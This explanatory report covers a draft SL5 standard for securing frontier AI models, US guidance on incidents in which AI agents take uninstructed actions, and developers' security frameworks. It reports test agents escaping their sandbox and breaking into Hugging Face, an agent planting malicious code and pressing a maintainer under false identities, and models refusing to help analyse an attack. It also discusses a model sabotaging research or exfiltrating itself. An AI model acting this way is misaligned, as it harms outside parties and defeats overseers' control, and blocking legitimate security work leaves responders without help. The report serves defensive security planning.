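Like NIST's own documents for AI, the draft is an overlay on the SP 800-53 catalogue. Each entry reproduces NIST's wording and adds guidance for SL5, often including values that NIST leaves blank. A developer that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add.

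Meeting the 43 controls would not bring a developer to SL5. The full standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information, and the 43 controls leave out most of what those requirements already cover. Ten of the 43 entries mainly refer the reader to NIST's guide to supply-chain security, SP 800-161. By comparison, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for a standard two levels lower.

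The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months for the switch. RAND expects the SL3 controls alone to take six to 12 months, so the target is realistic only for a developer that has already built the site, bought the chips and vetted the staff.

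### The threat model

The draft assumes RAND's strongest class of attacker, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion for one operation. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that such a developer would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A rival state would have strong reasons to steal the model or to stop the developer from using it.

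The draft protects four kinds of critical assets:

- "covered models", the frontier models that the developer decides are capable enough to need SL5
- research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model
- inputs, such as training data, which an attacker could poison
- outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation

This is much broader than RAND's 2024 study, which dealt only with the theft of weights. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) explained that sabotage matters too, because a rival that has caught up has less to gain from stealing a model and more from disrupting it. If AI systems were doing most of the research in two competing countries, she argued, a setback might put one of them permanently behind, though she admitted that nobody knows how long a delay that would take. Her argument is speculative, but sabotage would be a concern even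 without it, since a corrupted model could also harm the people who rely on it.

The draft also counts a model that acts against its developer as a kind of insider, because it might sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems. This version has no safeguards specific to this threat, though isolating the model from outside networks helps protect against it.

The developer sets the threshold for a covered model, which is a weakness. SL5 is expensive and inconvenient, so a company has an incentive to decide that its newest model falls just below it. A government that wanted to rely on the standard would need to set the threshold itself or have someone check the developer's decision.

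### Why buildings, chips and people come first

A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't easily add shielding to a finished data centre or a security feature to a finished chip. Chip makers have to include such features before tapeout, when they send a design to the factory. Vetting staff also takes time, and a company needs investigators, lawyers and monitoring systems before it can start.

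Thiergart and colleagues therefore chose the requirements that take longest to prepare and left most of the others for later versions. A developer that starts early might spend heavily on a level of security it never needs. The standard includes no cost estimates, so a company's board would have to work out the cost of preparing early.

### Choosing and building the site

The rules for buildings come from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms where intelligence staff handle their most sensitive material. Every machine on the developer's SL5 network, and every desk where someone can use that network, must be in a "Red Zone" that meets the applicable parts of those rules. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproofed barrier, normally without windows. People enter through two interlocking doors (PE-3(8)), so an intruder can't slip in behind an employee.

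Shielding keeps radio signals inside (PE-19(1)) so that a spy outside can't learn what a computer is doing from its stray emissions. Machines that process covered models also need shielded racks (SA-4) that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power. Thiergart and colleagues give a second, unusual reason for the racks, which is that an advanced model might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to communicate with the outside.

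The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones (SC-15(3)), so researchers there could not have a phone or join a video call at their desks. But a Red Zone can be an office in a city such as San Francisco, linked to a data centre elsewhere. Thiergart warned in 2025 that leading engineers would refuse to move to the desert to work beside the machines.

ICD 705 may need changes to suit AI data centres. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on data-centre security lists a talk by Luis Cosio, one of the draft's authors, on "AI705", an overlay on the directive.

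Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. Both work for the company that wants to start using the building, and the draft acknowledges uncertainty about whether their certification gives meaningful assurance. An outside assessor would be better for a site that has to resist a foreign state.

### Buying and checking the hardware

Contracts for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, must specify the security features the developer needs (SA-4). Suppliers pass the same security terms on to their subcontractors (SR-3(3)). The developer checks critical parts for tampering, for example with X-rays and electrical tests (SR-10), looks for counterfeits (SR-11), and tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them (SR-5(2)).

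Sampling should reveal a fault that all the chips share, such as a memory lock that doesn't work as promised. It is much less useful against someone who alters only a few. If 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 had a hidden backdoor, a test of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and even then it might miss the backdoor.

Tampering at the factory is even harder to detect. The draft requires chip makers to protect their products during design and manufacture (SR-9(1)), because a backdoor in the chip could bypass all the other safeguards. A developer can put this requirement in a contract but may have little ability to check the factory. Thiergart thinks moving production to the United States would take too long, so developers would need other safeguards in the meantime.

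Because of these checks, researchers get new chips later and have fewer to choose from. The draft also calls for several suppliers where feasible (SR-3(1)). This protects against a problem at one company, but engineers may have to make their software work on different hardware.

### Vetting staff

The developer gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access it involves (PS-2). Candidates complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the two highest levels, the developer also interviews candidates and their referees (PS-3). It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

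Staff obligations increase with the level (PS-6). Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. At least two people must approve operations on the weights, and one of them must hold SenL-5 (AC-3(2)), so bribing a single employee is not enough to get an operation approved.

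The draft also requires a team that combines information from security, personnel and legal staff to identify possible insider threats (PM-12). Google had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads long before it investigated him, and a team like this might have noticed them sooner.

The rule on unescorted access to Red Zones (PE-2(3)) seems unworkable as written. Only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted, though not alone, and everyone else needs a SenL-5 escort at all times. But SenL-5 is for the few people who have custody of the weights, while anyone who uses the SL5 network has to work in a Red Zone. The developer would have to give its highest clearance to hundreds of ordinary researchers or have custodians escort them all day. A later version could solve this by setting a lower clearance for offices than for the rooms that hold the weights.

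Private vetting is also limited because a company can't search intelligence files for a candidate's links to a foreign spy agency. Thiergart and colleagues accept that developers may need the government's help. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies can support willing AI companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

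Foreign staff are harder to screen. Thiergart said in 2025 that a very high proportion of technical staff at AI companies were not US citizens, and that some were perhaps irreplaceable. She also thought US clearance procedures were too slow for the industry. The draft doesn't require citizenship but leaves open how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard. It is also unclear how far a company may monitor its employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

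### Separating the networks

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or other external networks (SC-7). It contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the covered models and any machines that need direct access to their weights (SC-7(21)). An attacker who takes over a researcher's computer still has to get through a second boundary to reach the weights.

The SL5 standard calls its network "air-gapped". The term usually means that a network has no outside connection, but an SL5 network can include several sites linked over long distances. Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers (SC-8(1) and SC-29). If an attacker had a 10% chance of knowing a secret flaw in each device, they would have a 1% chance of knowing one in both, as long as the devices did not share components. The standard says it is unclear whether even two devices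 are enough against a state.

Each enclave must be in one building, and enclaves may not connect to each other directly. Staff move large files between them on encrypted disks. This makes it difficult to train one model at several sites, because the machines usually have to exchange updates far more often than staff could carry them. According to the draft, a daily exchange of disks is a speculative solution, and such training may be infeasible.

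The separation would also prevent a researcher using a machine on the SL5 network from searching the web, downloading a software library or asking an outside AI service about an error message.

### Bringing in data and code

Developers still need new data and software, so the draft requires a separate staging area where everything from outside waits for screening (AC-4). Automated systems look for poisoned training data, malicious instructions and inputs designed to mislead a model (AC-4(15)). People review what these systems flag or cannot classify (AC-4(9)). The developer keeps examples of attacks to improve its detectors, and records which detector version screened each item so that it can recheck old data.

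Even a low rate of false alarms would create a lot of work. Suppose a developer imports a billion documents and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand. A reviewer who spent a minute on each of the million flagged documents would need more than eight years of full-time work. The draft allows reviewers to check only a sample, which saves time but makes the developer rely more on the detectors.

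Those detectors are not good enough. Thiergart and colleagues say that even the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. Staging can stop known attacks and keep suspicious files away from the model, but a developer should not assume that data is safe just because it passed staging.

Before code can enter an enclave, the developer must test, approve and cryptographically sign it, and the enclave blocks all other programs from running (CM-7(5)). This would have stopped an unapproved update like the malicious versions of LiteLLM, although a reviewer could still approve a harmful program by mistake.

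### Training the model

Researchers are not allowed to write and run code interactively inside an enclave. To change a training program, they have to submit the new version for testing and signing before trying it on the covered model. If approval took four hours, a researcher could make only two attempts in a working day instead of the dozens they might otherwise make.

The rest of the SL5 network has looser rules to reduce this delay. Researchers can test new ideas there on less sensitive models, and covered models can write and run experiments in confined environments with few privileges. Only work that needs the weights has to go through the full process. This helps people who design experiments more than it helps interpretability researchers, who study a model's inner workings and often need to examine the weights.

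During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let them resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards do not protect checkpoints adequately. The SL5 draft has no control specifically for checkpoints, but its enclave rules would cover them if the developer treats them as covered models. The next version should state explicitly that they are covered models.

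### Letting results out

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave (SC-7(10)). RAND gives a figure for this limit, but the SL5 standard leaves each developer to calculate one from the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

RAND's example cap of 5% of the weights a year would allow a 2-terabyte model to output about 500 English words a second, or 43 million a day. Split among a thousand researchers, that is 43,000 words each per day, or about three hours of reading, so the cap would hardly restrict people who only read the model's answers.

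Automated research needs far more bandwidth. If each copy of a model wrote 30 words a second, the cap would allow the complete output of only about 17 copies to leave the enclave. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only what the next step needs. If the reasoning made up 95% of the text, removing it would allow more than 300 copies to work under the same cap. The covered model could also send out short research plans for weaker models to carry out elsewhere on the network.

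These methods save capacity, but a researcher might need the missing reasoning to find a mistake or notice that the model is misbehaving. A developer could keep the full record inside the enclave and let approved staff inspect it there.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Limiting the enclave's output does not stop an attacker from reading or changing the weights inside it. Developers normally encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but an accelerator has to decrypt them before using them. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by isolating them from the rest of the machine.

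The rest of the machine matters because an accelerator doesn't work alone. It sits in a server, called the host, whose main processor (CPU) runs the operating system, loads data and tells the accelerator what to do. In an ordinary server, an attacker who controls the host may be able to read the accelerator's memory. The draft therefore requires the accelerator to protect itself even when the host is under an attacker's control. It would work as follows:

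1. When the accelerator starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls it (SI-7(9) and SI-7(10)).
2. It uses a secret key stored in the chip to sign a report of its identity and settings. The sender checks this report, a process called attestation, before releasing any weights (IA-3).
3. The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory and only then decrypts them (SC-49).
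4. It runs only signed code (SI-7(15)), and encrypts any data it exchanges with other accelerators (SC-8(1)).
5. It encrypts the results before it lets the host use that memory again.

Commercial chips did not meet all these requirements as of the March 2026 draft. Thiergart and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, say that the company's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area of the CPU, known as a trusted execution environment, to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw there could therefore undermine the accelerator's protection too. The developer would have to trust two complicated products, often from different manufacturers, while the draft's design requires it to trust only one.

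In Ascend-CC, a design proposed in 2024, the user does not have to trust the CPU, and the accelerator controls access to its own memory. It remains a research design, and a developer could not simply install it on chips it already owns.

Physical attacks are another gap. According to the paper, commercial makers exclude them from their threat models, the lists of attacks that a product should withstand. That is reasonable for a typical cloud customer, who mainly worries about malicious software or other customers and relies on the data centre's guards to keep intruders out. But a state might recruit one of the guards or place an agent among the repair staff. Alone with a server, that person could try to read signals from the chip, attach equipment to its connections or replace a component.

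Encryption can't solve this completely, because the weights have to be readable somewhere in the accelerator during calculation. The draft requires tamper protection for every part of the chip where the weights are readable (SR-9), and suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects an attack. The shielded building and the two-person rule also make such an attack harder, and would matter even more until accelerators with this protection exist.

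Signed operations can also be dangerous in combination. One might copy data to a part of memory, and another might send that memory's contents off the chip. Each has a legitimate use, but an attacker who controls the host could run them in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues found no protection against this in current products.

One proposed solution is for the accelerator's firmware to accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC. Another is for the developer to join several operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and check that it can't leak data. The second method doesn't need the chip maker's help, but developers would have to write and check more complicated software. Neither method has an established record across the full range of training and research tasks.

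Finally, attestation shows that a chip runs firmware signed by its manufacturer, but not that the firmware is safe. An attacker who stole the manufacturer's signing key could make malicious firmware look genuine, much as LiteLLM's attackers used its publishing credential to release malicious packages.

### What developers could do now

A developer could meet some of the draft's requirements sooner than others. The table separates them based on what the authors say is missing.

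| Readiness | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Possible with existing methods | Red Zones, shielded racks, two-person approval, staff screening by a private company, staging areas, signed code, output limits, two encryption devices on each link |
| Needs new or modified accelerators | Memory isolation that the accelerator controls itself, code checks that do not depend on the CPU, protection against physical attack |
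| Needs research | Reliable detection of poisoned data and other hostile inputs, training across several sites, proof that approved operations cannot leak data in combination |
| May need government help | Deeper vetting, secure chip manufacturing, encryption devices certified by the NSA |

A developer could start on the first row immediately, and most of it would be useful even if SL5 never became necessary. The second row depends on chip makers, who need to hear from their customers years in advance. Since one developer may have little influence over a large manufacturer, several should agree on the features they want and ask for them together.

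### Customers, speed and the lack of a trial

The most obvious objection is that a company can't serve customers from a data centre that has no connection to the outside. Thiergart herself asked in 2025 whether a model could still answer requests under SL5. The draft avoids much of the problem by focusing on internal use, which the authors expect to become more valuable than sales. Less sensitive models could remain on ordinary systems.

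This works well for a model that the developer keeps to itself, including a new one before release. It doesn't work if the developer also sells access to that model from less secure commercial servers. The developer would have to keep its best model off the market for as long as the model needed SL5, while competitors might be selling theirs.

As a partial solution, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special data centres that run finished models at SL5, with strict internal divisions and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The researchers believe that developers could build these centres today with proven technology. But the limited connections, fixed software and restricted access would make them unsuitable for many purposes, including running a popular chatbot, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and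 pilot projects.

Slower research is a more serious objection for the developers the draft is aimed at, because they would automate research for speed. Thiergart has said that the extreme compartmentalisation common in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. To limit the slowdown, the draft applies the strictest rules only to the enclaves and allows city offices and private vetting. These choices should help, but the escort rule could cancel much of the benefit. According to MATS, the group plans to measure how much an air gap slows researchers. Until it does, claims that the slowdown is small or prohibitive are guesses.

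The draft is also untested. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as a first version, list their main uncertainties and invite corrections from developers and security specialists. They are building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. A prototype can show whether the equipment works together and researchers can do their jobs, but it can't fully show that the design would stop an attack by a state. Even an excellent test team would be much smaller than the 1,000-person operation in the threat model, and probably wouldn't know the same secret flaws or have years to prepare.

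The timetable may also be too slow. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but according to its description of the prototype project, developers will need the technology within one to two years. Accelerators with the missing protections may not be ready by then. If a developer trained a model that needed SL5 before those accelerators were available, it could move the weights to an isolated site, admit very few people and accept slower research. This would not meet the draft standard, but it would protect the model much better than an ordinary commercial network would.

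## Security incidents caused by AI agents in training and testing

The SL5 draft has no safeguards specific to a model that acts against its developer. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on a closely related problem, AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the production systems that process the site's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI described the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts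 to solve the test.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also accessed four other services, as Abdullahi reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

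### Why ordinary incident plans fall short

Many organisations base their incident plans on NIST's SP 800-61. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced one from 2012. Such plans suit an outside intruder, because the company can cut off the intruder's access and then look for damage. An agent has legitimate access, so responders have to check whether it used that access for the assigned task. An opinion article in Eurasia Review, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order.

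Work on AI incident response began before the Hugging Face intrusion. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to bring AI into incident response, and more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. Attendees pointed out that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an agent may behave differently when they repeat a test. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that agents may fail faster than people can react.

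Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also found that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not deal adequately with AI. It warned that a company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down much more than it needs to.

### Control incidents and near misses

The October guidance calls these events "SI control incidents", in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator did not foresee and ban it. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

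US law defines a cybersecurity incident differently, as an occurrence that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policies (44 U.S.C. § 3552). According to National Law Review, the agencies say that a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source in a control incident. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine's arm when it shouldn't may cause a control incident without breaking into anything.

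"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent's action. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent steal files, the agencies treat the theft as instructed, and ordinary cybersecurity procedures apply. Responders often won't know in the first few hours whether anyone directed the agent, so a company should stop the agent and save the evidence before classifying the event.

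The definition does not require harm. In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of advanced agents and found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of them, according to Eurasia Review. In one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the figures do not show how often commercial products take unauthorised actions.

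The British case looks like a full control incident under the October definition, because the agent had already acted against real people outside its task. Eurasia Review calls it a near miss because it did no known harm. The press release for the guidance (NSA, 2026) makes the distinction less clear by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". Companies that want comparable records should use the definition in the guidance itself.

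### The ten practices

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The agencies group its ten practices into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitoring. |
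| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Stop the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information with the public. |

**Prepare.** The agencies tell operators to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in a test environment. An agent should therefore have only the information and tools its task requires. Where possible, it should run on single-use machines. It should be able to reach only the network addresses on a strict list, through a gateway the operator monitors. Operators should pay particular attention to any way for an agent to copy model weights or run a model without supervision, because shutting down the original test would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

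A written rule that a test is offline is not enough to keep a model off the internet. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test that OpenAI ran with the security company Irregular. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise.

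An organisation should assess the risks of a run beforehand, and start or resume it only if senior leadership is satisfied with those risks. Senior leaders have the power to delay a product, and making them responsible for the decision makes it harder for them to say later that they didn't know about the danger. One assessment can cover several similar runs. The organisation should repeat the assessment when the model becomes more capable or is given new tools for a test, because leaders would otherwise be approving a risk that nobody has assessed.

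To detect incidents, operators should define what each agent may do, watch for activity outside those limits, and check that agents can't interfere with the monitoring. The limits need to be specific enough that an engineer on a night shift can recognise a breach without asking the researchers who designed the test.

When an agent causes a security incident, the organisation should automatically stop the affected run, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent obtained. It should also preserve whatever the investigation needs, including the model's weights, checkpoints, test environment, network logs and records of any actions that the controls rejected. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. Because an agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, people should verify the important facts and use models from a different family to cross-check them.

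Preserving evidence can conflict with other safeguards. Discarding a single-use machine may destroy the evidence on it, so the logs have to be stored elsewhere from the start. Saved copies of weights and checkpoints need the same protection as the originals. National Law Review advises companies to decide in advance how preserving evidence fits with their privacy duties and their rules for deleting old data.

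Incident responders also need AI tools that will not refuse to analyse an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its intrusion with frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company then switched to another model, GLM. A security team should find out before an emergency whether its usual AI tools will examine an attack.

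**Recover.** Before restarting, the organisation should rebuild from verified versions and repair or report any flaw the agent used. It should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Incidents during training need extra care because training may already have rewarded the unwanted behaviour. The agencies want recovery procedures that neither reinforce that behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

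**Reporting** should continue through all the other stages. The organisation should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to another target, and give their responders timelines and transcripts. The agencies invite it to follow any legally required reports with voluntary ones to NIST's CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, covering control incidents and near misses. These should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it entered. Where appropriate, the organisation should also inform the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

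### An invented incident

Suppose a developer spends a week testing an unreleased agent by having it organize a fictional company's accounts. A mistake in the network settings lets the agent reach the internet. On the third day, it signs in to a real supplier's website and downloads 40 invoices belonging to the supplier's customers. The agencies want senior leadership to approve starts and restarts. The other roles below are one reasonable way to divide the work.

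| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The security team assesses the run and lists the addresses the agent may reach | A senior executive approves the start | The testers and the engineers on call |
| Detect | An alert shows a connection to an address that is not on the list | The engineer on call declares a possible control incident | The head of incident response |
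| Respond | The run stops automatically; the team pauses similar agents, saves the evidence and finds the invoices | The head of incident response | The executive, the company's lawyers and, the same day, the supplier |
| Recover | The team corrects the settings and replays the agent's actions against the new controls | The executive approves the restart and records the remaining risk | The testers and the supplier |
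| Report | The lawyers identify the reports that the law requires, and the team prepares a full account | The chief lawyer for required reports, the executive for voluntary ones | CISA and the police as required, then CAISSI, the NSA's centre and the public |

The supplier should hear about the incident early. The developer can delete its copy of the invoices, but only the supplier can close the account that the agent used and check its own records for other activity. The supplier may also have to notify its customers.

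If the gateway had blocked the connection, the incident would probably have been a near miss. It would still be worth reporting, because another company might have the same mistake in its settings and a less reliable gateway.

### What the guidance adds to existing duties

The guidance creates no legal duty, and the agencies say it is not compliance advice. It gives companies a shared vocabulary, a list of preparations, and two government offices where they can report events that ordinary security reports might miss. National Law Review predicts that the definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, where courts may treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable care. If so, a developer that ignored them could be held liable even without action by a regulator.

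According to the guidance, US companies must still meet any existing obligation to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Those obligations may not cover a control incident that compromises no computer system, such as an agent sending false information to a stranger. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. A US Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

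Shared reports would help because developers often depend on the same outside testers. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to one fault in a single test scenario. A prompt report from the first company to find that fault could have warned the others.

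### What outside commentators want changed

An executive of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance neglects the organisations agents harm. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Victims may not notice such incidents on their own. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not detected its models' activity.

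Late notice can also leave victims without evidence. The Mitiga executive writes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm another. Companies typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days, he says. With logs kept that long, the Australians would have had six days to save the earliest records, and the companies in Google's case would already have lost theirs. Mitiga sells security services and so benefits from concern about such gaps, but the problem is real. The agencies could reduce it by setting a deadline of a few days to notify anyone whose systems an agent has entered, even if the investigation is unfinished.

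As a remedy, SC Media proposes contracts that let a company paying for AI testing ask, months later, whether its tests ran on a system that turned out to be faulty. The tester would need to record each run's settings and who approved them. This would help paying customers, but not bystanders like the supplier in the invented case, who have no contract with the tester.

An article in Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record of each incident that organisations could share across borders. The record would cover the agent's assignment and tools, what the agent did beyond them, how the operator detected and contained it, the effect on others, and the conditions for restarting. It would separate what investigators observed from their theories about the agent's intentions. Companies could give technical details to regulators in confidence and publish a summary. The cost could burden small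 research teams, so the article also suggests common templates and shared test facilities.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 for AI, according to MeriTalk. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part would matter most to the many companies that use agents in daily work, because the October practices address those companies only secondarily.

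## How secure the leading developers are, and who checks

Congress has not passed a general requirement that AI developers protect their models, so the leading companies write their own rules and publish them in safety frameworks. These frameworks require stronger security for more capable models.

### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's commitments in 2025 came from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy called for ASL-3 if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that it did. The company described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for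 access to the model's weights and limits on outbound data.

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies and most dishonest employees. The standard did not cover states that specifically target the company. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, such as people with lasting access to the systems that process the model weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

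The 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The levels are plausibly higher for AI research because a state able to steal weights usually has its own weapons experts, but a model that automates research could help it overtake the country it stole from. Google's commitments also depend partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

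The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework lists types of security controls, such as access management and monitoring, but doesn't tie them to a RAND security level.

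| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Protection | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 | States that target the company; sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Help with such weapons or with cyberattacks | SL2 | Crime syndicates, insiders and states |
| Google DeepMind | Faster or automated AI research | SL3 or SL4 | All but the simplest state operations at SL3; top-priority ones at SL4 |
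| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in three areas | OpenAI's own standard | Not stated as a class of attacker |

Anthropic's standard stated clearly that it did not aim to resist foreign intelligence services. A government could work out from Google's standard whether Google could resist them, but it would have to ask OpenAI for that information.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy and OpenAI's rules for Astra

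On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publishing roadmaps of planned safeguards and regular risk reports.

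A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models will soon belong to companies with weaker security. But the old pledge gave Anthropic's security staff a strong bargaining position, since the company could not train its next model until they were ready. Under the new policy, the company can train that model even if it admits that its defences are inadequate.

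Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated risk thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds need revision as researchers learn more about what models can do, but a company that sets its own can also loosen them when they become burdensome, and outsiders have to read each edition closely to notice.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. According to Reuters, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.

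In this case a framework worked as intended, because a suspected ability led to stricter rules before release, even though this had some downside for the company. But OpenAI itself judged the model, chose the controls and decided when they were good enough. The limits on customers also would not stop someone who stole Astra's weights, so securing the machines that store them is at least as important.

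### The report that both companies are near SL3

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Reuters, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the claim and that neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

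Brianna Rosen, one of two former officials who spoke to the newspaper on the record, commented on the rating. She used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a state such as China. Rosen is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. The institute has called for more government help with developers' security, so she is not a disinterested source.

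"Just below SL3" can describe companies with very different levels of security. A developer with 250 of the 262 controls on RAND's list for SL3 could fairly use the phrase, but the 12 it lacked might include the rule that keeps model weights off ordinary servers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the gaps are minor without seeing the assessments. The reported ratings also cover only two companies, so they do not show whether Google DeepMind is more secure.

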